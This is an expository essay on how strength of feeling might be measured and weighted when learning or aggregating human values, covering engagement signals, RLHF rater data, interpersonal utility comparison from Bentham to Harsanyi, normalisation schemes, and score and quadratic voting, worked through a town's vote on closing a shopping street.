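# Strength of feeling as a signal in learning and aggregating human values

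## What strength of feeling could tell a system that learns values

People differ in what they want and in how much they want it. Economists and voting theorists call how much a person prefers one option to another "preference intensity". Anyone who combines many people's wishes has to decide what to do about it. Committees and electorates have always had this problem, and the engineers who rank social media feeds or train language models on human judgements now have it too. The engineers' evidence about intensity comes mainly from how strongly people react to something and how much importance they assign to it after thinking about it, and these often conflict.

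A football supporter sees a post about her club's new badge and writes a long, furious reply. When a friend asks, she says she doesn't want more posts like it, and when asked again a day later, she says the badge hardly matters to her. A designer who ranks posts by the replies they draw will show her more about badges, while one who ranks them by what she wants to see will show her fewer. If the club polls supporters on whether to keep the badge, the fact that she says it hardly matters to her is a reason to give her opinion little weight, however angry her reply was.

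Her reply is an example of engagement, which means recorded behaviour toward content, such as clicks, replies, reposts and time spent. The reply's heated tone is an example of expressed intensity, the strength of feeling shown in words, clicks, emoji, replies or ratings, which may differ from what a person feels. She withholds endorsement, which is a person's approval, on reflection, of a preference, a reaction or a piece of content. Her answer, "hardly at all", is a measure of considered importance, which is how much a person says something matters after thinking about it.

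Other people are in her position. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied twenty American social media users aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but still engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Asked to build a feed for an imaginary user, the participants made one of higher quality than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and found it more satisfying. The researchers had screened out the four people who showed no gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study can't show how common the gap is. It does show that people who have the gap can describe it and know whether they would rather a feed served their stated preferences or their behaviour.

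### Four things that strength of feeling can mean

The question "How strongly do you feel?" conflates several quantities. Consider three residents of a town that is deciding whether to close a shopping street to cars.

| | Direction | Preference intensity | Certainty | Expressed intensity | Considered importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | for closing | high | low | low | high |
| Ben | for closing | low | high | high | low |
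| Cleo | against | high | high | low | low |

Ana has asthma and lives above the street. Closing it would change her life unless the lorries were rerouted behind her house. She doesn't know whether they would be, so she stays quiet at the public meeting. Ben wants the same thing as Ana but differs from her in everything else. He has no doubts and shouts, but he would barely notice the difference and admits this afterwards. Cleo loathes the detour and has never wavered about it, but she tells nobody, and on reflection she regards avoiding it as a small luxury that shouldn't count for much. For any two of the last four columns, at least one resident is high in one and low in the other.

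Some economists would object to the example of Cleo. They would say that a preference is what someone wants all things considered, so her reflection has already lowered its intensity and the table counts the same thing twice. That is a fair definition, but the problem remains because nobody who collects clicks or ratings observes preferences defined that way.

Psychologists group many attributes of attitudes, including certainty, importance and extremity, under the heading of attitude strength. In *Attitude Strength*, Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023) review decades of attempts to reduce these attributes to one factor or a few clusters, and conclude that they are still best treated as distinct. Even a single attribute such as knowledge can divide in two, because how much people know about a topic is sometimes only weakly related to how much they believe they know.

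Strength of preference and certainty are distinct, but they can be correlated. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of AI answers, then repeat the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and the choices they had first marked "slightly better" were less stable than the others. Stability over time is one sign of certainty, so the weaker preferences in this small sample also seem to have been less certain.

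The gap between feeling and expression is better documented. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) messaged people within fifteen minutes of their tweeting about American politics and asked how outraged they had felt while writing. Other users then read the same tweets and judged the writers' outrage. In each of three studies, the readers' ratings correlated with the writers' own but were about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. There was no such gap for happiness. The writers may have expressed more anger than they felt, since angry posts win approval from allies, or the readers may have seen anger that the text did not express. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found a processing error that had duplicated some of the observations, corrected it, and reproduced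 the effects.

### What choices and answers can measure

Most data on what people want are ordinal, meaning they show which option a person prefers but not by how much. A ballot with one cross on it is ordinal, and so is a rater's choice between two chatbot answers. In cardinal data, the size of the difference between options is also meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of temperature, where 43°C is as much hotter than 41°C as 29°C is than 27°C. This is an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but the zero and unit are arbitrary.

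The classic way to get cardinal data from choices is to use gambles. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, and we set the utility of A at 1 and of C at 0. We then offer them a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If they are indifferent when p is 0.9, then B has utility 0.9, so the step from C up to B is nine times the step from B up to A. The procedure doesn't measure how large this person's whole scale is relative to a neighbour's, so the two people's utilities can't be compared directly.

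Some decisions depend on how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. The system can't make this choice just from knowing that people prefer good to mediocre and mediocre to catastrophic. Strength of preference also helps a model fill in comparisons that nobody made. If a person strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, the model can infer that they prefer B to C.

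A second distinction is between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but AI researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often take the approach for granted, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). For example, many designers of recommender systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

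Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a kind host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest ate without thinking and hopes the host will take the bowl away. Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next item; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Longer sessions would mean happier users if there were no impulsive self, but in this model a session can lengthen either because the content got better or because impulse drove more of the decisions. Session length alone can't distinguish the two, and a platform that aims only at its users' welfare can still make them worse off.

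The model stipulates that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, an idea with precedent in philosophy. Richard Arneson defined a person's ideally considered preferences as those she would have after full deliberation with all the relevant information, "in a calm mood, while thinking clearly and making no reasoning errors". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there seems to be no easy way to work out what those preferences would be. Survey answers are a poor substitute because people answer hastily or in ways that make them look good. The distinction between stated and revealed preferences also doesn't match the one between reflection and impulse. Buying a house reveals a preference through behaviour, but people usually think it over first, whereas an angry reply can state a preference on impulse.

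Stated preferences carry some information about behaviour. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of 698 news readers, the category a reader clicked most was among their declared interests 77% of the time, compared with 55 to 62% by chance. But the declared interests covered little of the range of categories that people clicked. These figures don't show whether a news site should serve readers' declared interests or what they click.

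### A weight for each person

Many ways of combining people's wishes fit one formula. The system picks the option x that maximises

$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i \, u_i(x)$$

where u_i(x) is the utility of x to person i and w_i is the weight that person i's utility gets. The economist John Harsanyi derived this form from assumptions about rational choice, with comparisons between people entering through the weights, as *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recounts; Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem covers the case where only rankings are available.

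A judgement that one person gains or loses more than another is called an interpersonal comparison, and the formula requires one. Doubling every number in u_i and halving w_i leaves the sum unchanged, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone has fixed the units. Normalisation fixes them by rescaling each person's reported intensities so that they can be added to other people's.

The simplest policy is to give each person a weight that doesn't depend on their feelings. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a rule of this type, which represents each stakeholder's priorities as a list of numbers, scales every list to length one and takes the plain average. Suppose one stakeholder's priorities on two criteria are (8, 6) and another's are (0.3, 0.4). After scaling they become (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the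 average is (0.7, 0.7). The first list was originally twenty times the length of the second, but this has no effect on the result. Ignoring the difference is right if it reflected only a habit of expressing priorities strongly, or if an equal say matters more than unequal stakes, but wrong if the first stakeholder really had twenty times as much to lose.

A designer can instead weight people's values by how strongly they react. This assumes that people show what they feel, that their feelings match what they stand to gain or lose, and that equally strong reactions reflect equally strong feelings in different people. It also treats acts that take little effort, such as liking a post, as if they took a lot. In an analysis by Stefan Leach's team of more than 1.2 million posts on X, moral outrage brought more likes and reposts but no more signatures on petitions, according to Neuroscience News.

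Weighting by stated importance avoids relying on momentary emotion, but it assumes that people know what matters to them, report it honestly and use the scale in the same way. The first assumption is weaker than it sounds. In an experiment that Petty and colleagues describe, students read arguments for a new university internet policy and then took a quiz that they were told showed how much they had thought about it. In fact, the experimenters had made the quiz either easy or very hard. Students given the easy quiz believed they had thought more, and they became more certain of their opinions and readier to act on them, although they had done no extra thinking. The experiment concerned certainty, and stated importance may be more reliable, but both are people's reports about their own minds.

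The remaining option is to measure strength of feeling in money. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking raters of AI answers how much they would pay to get the answer they prefer. Having to pay discourages exaggeration, at least when the money is real. But this method assumes that a pound is worth the same to everyone, when fifty pounds is a week's food for one person and a trivial amount for another.

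### How language models learn from raters

A language model fresh from its first training continues text plausibly, but not always usefully. The standard method for making it more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes in three steps. First, paid raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and score any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Either way, developers pool the judgements of many people, which is why *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) and the survey *AI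 Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) both treat RLHF as a problem of collective choice.

The raters supply ordinal data and the reward model produces numbers, so the sizes must come from somewhere. They come from an assumption about error. The usual one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss under the name of Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose the better option more reliably the larger its advantage. For two answers A and B it gives

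$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(A) - U(B))}}$$

where β measures how consistent the rater is. A rater who picks A three times in four yields β(U(A) − U(B)) = ln 3, or about 1.1. A careful rater with a mild preference would produce that number, and so would an erratic rater with a strong one. Intensity and consistency enter only as a product, and these choices can't pull them apart.

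Ghafouri and colleagues add that, worse, the rater may have had no preference and clicked only because the task required it. When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many judgements rest on stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly good and the other clearly bad. They worry about value-laden questions, where a system that learns values most needs the data.

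### Three questions for any signal of intensity

Strength of feeling could tell the system how much is at stake for a person, meaning how much better or worse the outcome would be for her or for the things she cares about on reflection. But the signal can be wrong in either direction. The football supporter's reply overstates the stakes, and Ana's silence at the public meeting understates them. The second error is harder to notice because silence leaves no record.

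Another test is whether the signal can be compared between people. Response time may pass the first test but fail this one. Raters tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are generally faster than others. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore rank comparisons by speed only within groups, such as one rater's own answers. This ranking identifies which of a rater's preferences are strong, but not whether one rater cares more than another, which is the comparison that w_i requires.

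A signal of strong feeling can change once a system rewards it, as anger does on social media. The British Psychological Society reports in *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* that likes and shares "teach" people to express more outrage later. People can also exaggerate stated importance, since anyone who learns that a higher rating brings more influence can give everything the top mark without giving anything up. Even if a designer finds that a signal tracks people's considered views well, weighting by it gives the people who produce it a reason to produce more.

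## An intense minority against a lukewarm majority

The 100 residents of a town vote on whether to close its shopping street to cars. Sixty of them would find the street slightly nicer, and would gain 1 unit of utility each. The other 40 would have to drive a long way round every day, and would lose 3 units each. Under majority rule the closure passes by 60 votes to 40. Someone who adds up utilities would reject it, because the gains come to 60 units and the losses to 120. (A reward model trained only on which answer each rater prefers can likewise favour the answer with the lower total.)

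But the sum depends on the size of the units, which we can't learn from the ballots. If we triple the scale for the 60 supporters, their gains come to 180 and the closure passes. We could also rescale everyone's scores to the same range, giving each person's better option 1 and the worse one 0.

| How we treat the numbers | Total gain to the 60 | Total loss to the 40 | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
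| As first written | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 3 = 120 | fails |
| Supporters' scale tripled | 60 × 3 = 180 | 40 × 3 = 120 | passes |
| Everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 1 = 40 | passes |

With two options, the last method always gives the majority what it wants, because each person has one unit at stake. The minority can win only if it is justified to count an opponent's loss as bigger than a supporter's gain. Philosophers and economists have disagreed for more than two centuries about whether such comparisons between people can be justified.

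### Adding up feelings

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham told legislators to value the pleasures and pains of each person an act affects by their intensity, duration, certainty and several other features, and then add up the results. He had doubts about this addition. In an unpublished note he compared it to adding twenty apples to twenty pears, which doesn't make forty of anything, but he thought political reasoning could not do without it.

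Francis Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) takes as its unit the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and treats it as equal for everyone. A resident who loses 3 units drops by three noticeable steps. But a resident who can tell apart thirty grades of annoyance would then count for three times as much as a neighbour who can tell apart ten, even if the worst grade is equally bad for both. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, still finds the unit useful and defends comparisons between people on grounds of common sense and practical need. Edgeworth drew from it the less appealing conclusion that differences in people's capacity for pleasure gave some support to the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex.

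Robbins (1932) attacked such reasoning in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, where the target was a popular argument for redistribution. According to that argument, people value an extra pound less the more money they have, so moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted the premise as a claim about one person's choices but denied that it could be used to compare two people's satisfaction. If economists disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch what A buys. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because A and B may each claim to get more. Testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins wrote that if someone insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much enjoyment from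 an income as their inferiors did, we might be indignant but "we could not refute him".

Robbins thought people could keep making comparisons as long as they didn't present the underlying assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction as a scientific finding. Western democracies assume for tax purposes that people in similar circumstances have this equal capacity, and Robbins believed that modern societies built on any other assumption were unstable. Robbins could therefore have voted with the 40 residents while rejecting an economist's claim that science supported their position.

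### Why measuring intensity is not enough

Kenneth Arrow went further and left intensity out altogether. *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) states that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" and lets a voting rule use only each person's ranking of the options.

With two options this causes no great trouble. With three it does. Suppose one voter ranks A above B above C, a second ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority has no consistent ranking. Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority rule. When there are at least three options, no rule that relies on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

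- It produces a consistent collective ranking whatever the voters' preferences are.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how people regard x and y, and not on their views of other options.
- No single voter always gets their way.

An obvious response is to collect cardinal data, for instance by offering people gambles. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen showed that this doesn't help as long as the data stay incomparable between people. The reason is that gambles fix a person's utilities only up to a change of zero and unit:

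$$u_i \;\to\; a_i + b_i u_i, \qquad b_i > 0$$

where a_i and b_i can be different for every person. Suppose that a resident's utilities are 0 for the open street and 1 for the closed one. Multiplying by 1,000 turns them into 0 and 1,000, which describes the same resident equally well. A rule that has to give the same verdict on both descriptions can't make any use of the size of the gap. It could give the gap a meaningful size by comparing it with the gap between two other options, since the ratio survives the multiplication. But Arrow's third condition forbids looking at other options. All that remains is that the resident prefers the closed street, which is what the ranking already told us.

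*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) describes three types of comparison between people and reports that any one of them makes Arrow's conditions jointly satisfiable. We might compare gains and losses, for example by saying that closing the street harms one resident three times as much as it benefits another. We might compare levels, by saying that one resident is worse off than another. Or we might know only whether each person is above or below some shared zero, such as the line between pleasure and pain. Adding up gains and losses in the street vote requires the first type. With levels alone, we could choose the option under which the worst-off resident does best, but we couldn't weigh a loss of 3 against gains of 1. The economists Blackorby and Bossert also regard richer information about well-being as the most promising way out of Arrow's result.

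### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

John Harsanyi wanted to show that a reasonable society would add up utilities, however hard they are to measure. His theorem in "Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility" (1955) has three premises. The first is that each individual's preferences over risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, so a person values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes. The second is that society's preferences obey the same axioms. The third is that whenever every individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is too. It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any decision.

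To see why, suppose the town tosses a fair coin and will close the street on heads and leave it open on tails. By the first premise, each resident's utility from the toss is the average of their utilities from the two outcomes. By the second, the town's welfare from the toss is the average of its welfare from the two outcomes. By the third, the town's welfare depends only on the residents' utilities. So the function that turns utilities into welfare must give the same result whether we average the residents' utilities first or average the town's welfare afterward. The same must hold for the weighted averages that biased coins produce, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) meets this condition.

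Critics have attacked the second premise in particular. If two patients need the only dose of a drug, many of us would prefer a coin toss to handing it to one of them, although both outcomes of the toss are equally good. Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that a society with that preference violates Harsanyi's axioms. Sen raised a different worry, that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Someone who turns down risky bets may dislike risk rather than care less about the prize.

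For the street vote, the theorem's main limitation is that it doesn't set the weights. Harsanyi's three premises allow a weight of 1 for everyone, which defeats the closure, but also a weight of 3 for each supporter, which passes it. Harsanyi filled this gap with a principle about evidence. If two people behave alike in every way we can observe, we have no reason to assume a hidden difference in how much they feel. Harsanyi argued that we rely on this principle whenever we credit other people with minds at all.

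### Choosing a scale

List considers far more evidence than anyone has, including facial expressions, heartbeat, neural activity and how spontaneously a person picks one option over another. Even this would not settle comparisons of utility between people. The economist William Stanley Jevons had already imagined a mind a thousand times more sensitive to everything than its neighbours', a difference nobody could ever detect. List concludes that comparisons are nonetheless possible, by analogy with translation. Willard Van Orman Quine argued that a foreigner's behaviour never proves that "gavagai" means "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part", yet translators can rely on long-standing conventions to settle the matter. We can settle comparisons of utility in a similar way if we give certain states of affairs the same moral significance for everyone, or if we stipulate that some observable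 sign stands for the same amount of utility in everyone.

I find this persuasive as an account of what designers have to do, though it gives them no help in choosing the sign.

Normalisation is the usual choice. Range normalisation, the method in the table above, gives everyone the same distance between their best and worst options. Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, cite a proof by Dhillon and Mertens that adding up utilities on this scale is the only method that satisfies a set of desirable axioms.

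Rescaling erases intensity when there are only two options, but preserves some of it when there are several issues. Suppose the town is also voting on a library. The 60 supporters of the street closure have 1 unit at stake on the street and 3 on the library, while the 40 opponents have 3 on the street and 1 on the library. Rescaling each person's total from 4 units to 1 makes the closure a gain of a quarter of a unit for each supporter and a loss of three quarters for each opponent. The gains come to 15 and the losses to 30, so the closure fails. Tripling the supporters' stakes on both issues would not change the result, because their total would still be rescaled to 1. This method assumes that everyone has equally much at stake overall, which is false if the 40 are poor and ill and the 60 would be fine whatever the town did.

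Range normalisation also breaks Arrow's third condition. Suppose the vote is again only about the street, and someone adds a proposal for an incinerator, which the 60 supporters of closure rate 9 units below the open street and the 40 opponents are indifferent to. The supporters' range grows from 1 to 10, so the closure is now worth only a tenth of a unit to each of them. Their gains total 6, the opponents' losses are still 40, and the street stays open. Anyone who can add an option with no chance of winning to the ballot can exploit this.

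Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, which gives everyone's utilities the same spread. With two options, it too reduces to majority rule. With ten, a person who loves one option and is indifferent among the other nine has a gap of about 3.3 between the favourite and the rest, while a person who likes five and dislikes five has a gap of 2. Range normalisation would give both a gap of 1. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defended variance normalisation in 2020 as the better way to give people an equal say, but its results also depend on which options are listed.

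### Dahl's problem and Kendall and Carey's reply

Political scientists approached the question differently, by asking what a constitution could do for an intense minority. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl wrote of majority rule that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation." He observed that someone who accepts it when both sides care equally might find it intolerable when a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a large minority strongly prefers another.

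Dahl nevertheless found no workable exception. It is hard to observe intensity and to decide when a minority's feelings are strong enough. American institutions that supposedly protect intense minorities favor groups on other grounds. Equal representation in the Senate, for instance, gives voters in small states extra weight whether or not they care more. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Preface to democratic theory*, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem, and credited the survival of American democracy to a broad agreement on values that keeps most disputes small. That agreement is missing when two large groups feel strongly and oppose each other, as before the Civil War. Morgan, in a reply to Dahl, called the perplexity about judging intensity "peculiar" and complained that Dahl had refused to wrestle with the ethics.

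*The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) begins with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of them have mild preferences, but Mr Smith is exhausted, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey deny that a strong preference deserves to win just because it is strong, though some theorists would find it obvious that Mr Smith should get his way. They care about what the losers will do. They argue that a government that ignores intensity loses the cooperation it needs, so a good political system lets each side predict correctly how the other will react. They doubt that polls asking people whether they agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure intensity in this sense, or that ordinary voters could make such predictions in an election.

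This makes intensity easier to observe, but it turns the signal into a warning of trouble, so a group that suffers quietly gets no hearing. For example, Kendall and Carey gave the American system "an A+" for the Civil War because John C. Calhoun had warned the Senate in 1850 that agitation over slavery would end in disunion. Calhoun spoke for slaveholders. The enslaved had far more at stake, but the system gave them no way to deliver such a warning.

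Counting intensity would have changed one result out of eight in a survey that Casella and Sanchez ran in 2016. They recruited 647 Californians online, split them into two samples, and asked how they would vote on four ballot proposals. Each respondent then divided 100 points among the proposals according to their importance, so the points measured considered importance and the fixed total normalised them across respondents. In seven of the eight results, the side with more votes also had more points. The exception was a proposal to make police report undocumented immigrants, which lost by 129 votes to 125 in one sample although its supporters had assigned it more points. The respondents were not a random sample of the electorate, and the survey covered only four proposals. Still, votes and points favoured different sides only when the vote was almost tied, and the street vote, with its threefold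 difference in stakes, may be an unusual case.

### Fanatics, expensive tastes and meddlers

Even if we could measure strength of feeling perfectly, we would still have to decide whether strong feelings deserve extra weight. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from each sacrifice than its victims lose. Maximising total utility would require sacrificing everyone to it. In the town, a single resident who loses 1,000 units from the closure would outweigh the other 99. A fanatic who thinks cars are sacred might sincerely report such a loss, and asking them to reflect might not help, because fanatics tend to still endorse their convictions afterwards.

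Defenders of adding up can reply that we are bad at imagining the monster. We picture a greedy person, when the example requires someone whose life really is going thousands of times better or worse. If closing the street would keep an ambulance from reaching one resident, most people would let that outweigh 60 slightly nicer shopping trips. The monster example does show the danger of trusting people's reports of how strongly they feel. Normalisation limits how much a fanatic can claim, but it places the same limit on the resident who needs the ambulance.

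In "What Is Equality?" (1981), Ronald Dworkin argued that if society tried to make everyone equally well off, it would have to give more money to a person who had deliberately acquired a taste for luxuries. A similar problem arises in a sum of utilities when people cultivate strong feelings. A resident who has trained himself to find detours unbearable gets more influence than a neighbour who has learned to put up with them. An expensive taste does not have this effect by itself, because if champagne gives one person no more pleasure per bottle than beer gives another, maximising the total means buying the beer.

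G. A. Cohen's answer was to hold people responsible only for tastes they could have avoided. That works in principle, but the number a voting rule receives doesn't show how the person acquired the taste. Dworkin instead held people responsible for ambitions they identify with, while cravings they wish they didn't have may count as handicaps. This complicates the case for giving endorsed preferences more weight. A designer might do so because they are the person's own, but for Dworkin that is a reason not to compensate her for the expense of satisfying them.

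People also have strong preferences about how others live. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin objected that counting these "external" preferences lets some people's interests count twice, once through their own wishes and again through the wishes of those who favour them. Suppose a woman would gain 3 units from painting her house purple, and five neighbours who never walk past it would each lose 1 unit from knowing about it. Their total loss of 5 units exceeds her gain, so she would not be allowed to paint the house if the decision were made by adding up preferences.

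Harsanyi later proposed leaving out preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but this requires knowing people's motives. Leaving out all preferences about other people would also exclude parents' wishes for their children. A better answer is that the meddlers can win even when intensity isn't counted. With only two disapproving neighbours, adding up intensities lets the woman paint her house, by 3 units to 2, but a majority vote stops her, by two votes to one. If her house is nobody else's business, she needs a right that neither method can override.

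### Score voting and exaggeration

Score voting is the most direct way to let voters express intensity. Each voter gives every option a score, say from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. Suppose all the residents score honestly. Everyone gives the open street 5, while the 60 supporters of closing it give the closed street 6 and the 40 opponents give it 2. The closed street gets 360 + 80 = 440 points and the open street gets 500, so the minority wins, and the winning option is also the one with the higher sum of utilities.

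Suppose one supporter gives the closed street 10 and the open street 0. Her contribution to the margin rises from 1 point to 10. With honest scores the closure lost by 60 points, so if seven supporters do this, they add 63 points and it passes by 3. The opponents can exaggerate too. If everyone does, the closed street gets 600 points and the open street gets 400, which is the majority vote multiplied by ten. In a two-way race, an extreme ballot never does worse than an honest one and sometimes does better, so residents who want to win have no reason to hold back. If only some people realise this, the result is worse than majority rule in one respect, because residents who give honest or modest scores lose influence to everyone else.

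With three or more options, a high score for a voter's second choice may help it beat their third, but may also help it beat their first. Middling scores are still rarely the best strategy in a large election, because if one extra point for an option helps a voter on balance, ten extra points usually help more.

Strategic voting can preserve some information about intensity. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that it is beneficial if we judge outcomes by total utility. A voter who only slightly prefers her favourite to a compromise candidate will readily switch to the compromise, while one who cares a great deal will hold out, so their votes partly reflect how much they care. The street vote offers no compromise to switch to, and a voter can exaggerate her score without giving anything up. Under Casella and Sanchez's fixed budget of points, she does give something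 up, because points spent on one proposal are no longer available for the others. Quadratic voting goes further by making each additional vote on the same proposal cost more than the last.

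## Quadratic voting, where extra votes cost more

Under quadratic voting, people can buy as many votes on a proposal as they like, and the total price is the square of the number they buy. One vote costs £1, two cost £4 and three cost £9, so the third vote alone costs £5. The side with more votes wins. Some versions use real money and others give everyone the same budget of credits. Both discourage the exaggeration that distorts score voting, but only the version with money can show when one person has more at stake than another.

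### Why the price is a square

Suppose a resident would pay up to u pounds to have her side win the street vote, and each vote she buys raises the chance of winning by p. If she buys v votes, her expected gain after paying for them is

$$p\,u\,v - v^2$$

Each extra vote is worth pu to her, however many she already has. The cost of a little more voting power is 2v, which rises as she buys. She should stop when the two are equal:

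$$v = \frac{pu}{2}$$

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and counting the votes amounts to adding up the stakes.

Only a quadratic price leads a resident to buy votes in proportion to her stake. At a flat price per vote, she would buy none if the price was above pu, the value of each vote to her, and as many as she could afford if it was below. If the total price was the cube of the number of votes, someone with three times the stake would buy only about 1.7 times as many votes.

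In the street vote, suppose one unit of utility is worth £100 to everyone, p is 0.01, and people can buy fractions of votes.

| | Stake each | Votes each | Payment each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 supporters | £100 | 0.5 | £0.25 | 30 |
| 40 opponents | £300 | 1.5 | £2.25 | 60 |

The closure fails by two to one, the same ratio as the two sides' stakes. The town collects £105 and could return it in equal shares of £1.05, in which case each supporter would lose the vote but end up 80p better off.

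A supporter who wanted to exaggerate could buy ten votes for £100. The extra 9.5 votes would raise her chance of winning by 9.5 percentage points, which is worth £9.50 to her, so she would lose about £90.

The number of votes people buy depends on their estimate of p, the probability that one vote changes the outcome. A resident who puts p at 0.03 will buy three times as many votes as a neighbour who has the same stake but puts it at 0.01. Someone who is sure of the result will buy none. The system therefore gives extra weight to people who overestimate their own influence.

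### When the votes add up to the right answer

In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) studied voters who each work out p for themselves, knowing that the others are doing the same. They proved that the expected welfare loss from wrong decisions shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows.

Their model has two options. Each voter's stake is drawn independently from the same distribution, which has upper and lower limits and is known to everyone. Voters know their own stakes but nobody else's, act alone, and care only about the outcome and the money they spend. The model also smooths the result, so that a vote total very close to zero produces something between a clear win and a clear loss. (One could think of this as the chance of a recount.)

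The theorem holds even though p is not the same for everyone. If the two sides' stakes balance on average, votes are very nearly proportional to stakes. If one side has more at stake, proportionality can fail for a few people on the other side. Most voters then buy tiny numbers of votes, so a person with an exceptionally large stake may find it worthwhile to buy enough to overturn the result alone. Lalley and Weyl call such people extremists. They can't be common, because if they were, the majority would buy more votes to protect itself. The chance that the electorate contains an extremist is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so the wrong decisions extremists cause become rare as the electorate grows.

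This result is about large electorates, so it doesn't guarantee a good decision in a town of 100. It also measures welfare in money. Suppose that two residents would suffer equally from the detour, but a pound matters only a tenth as much to one of them because he is rich. He would pay ten times as much to avoid the detour, so he buys ten times as many votes. They cost him a hundred times as much, but they still give him ten times the influence. Returning the money raised in equal shares compensates his neighbour but doesn't give her any more influence.

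### Equal credits in place of money

The usual reply to the objection about wealth is to give everyone the same number of credits, which they can spend only on votes, and to put several issues on the ballot. With 100 credits, a voter can buy ten votes on one issue, or five on each of four, or eight on one and six on another. Leftover credits are worthless, so a voter who buys more votes on one issue gives up only votes on the others.

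Let u_k be the voter's stake in issue k, and again let each vote have the same chance of changing the outcome. Casella and Sanchez present a simple model, suggested to them by Glen Weyl, in which the best way to spend 100 credits is

$$v_k = \frac{10\,u_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}}$$

The votes are still proportional to the voter's stakes, but the denominator scales everybody's list of stakes to the same length, as the heart transplant rule did with stakeholders' priorities. Someone who cares enormously and equally about four issues buys five votes on each, and so does someone who cares slightly and equally about all four. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, credits fix each person's weight at one divided by the length of their list. The votes measure the relative strength of each person's own concerns, but not whether one person's concerns are stronger than another's.

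If the street closure is the only item on the ballot, everyone spends their whole budget on it and it passes by 600 votes to 400. The opponents, a minority with stronger feelings, need a second issue on the ballot to win. If the town also votes on the library, where supporters of the closure have three units at stake and opponents have one, each supporter puts about 3.2 votes on the street and each opponent about 9.5, and the closure fails by 379 votes to 190.

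Casella and Sanchez describe two conditions under which such a result maximises welfare. The first is that people's lists really are similar in length, perhaps because the ballot covers so many issues that everyone has plenty at stake somewhere. The second is that we have decided to scale the lists to a similar length when judging welfare, in which case the system succeeds by definition. The first condition fails when a disabled resident has more at stake than her neighbours in the buses, the clinic and the library, and it would still fail if the ballot covered more issues.

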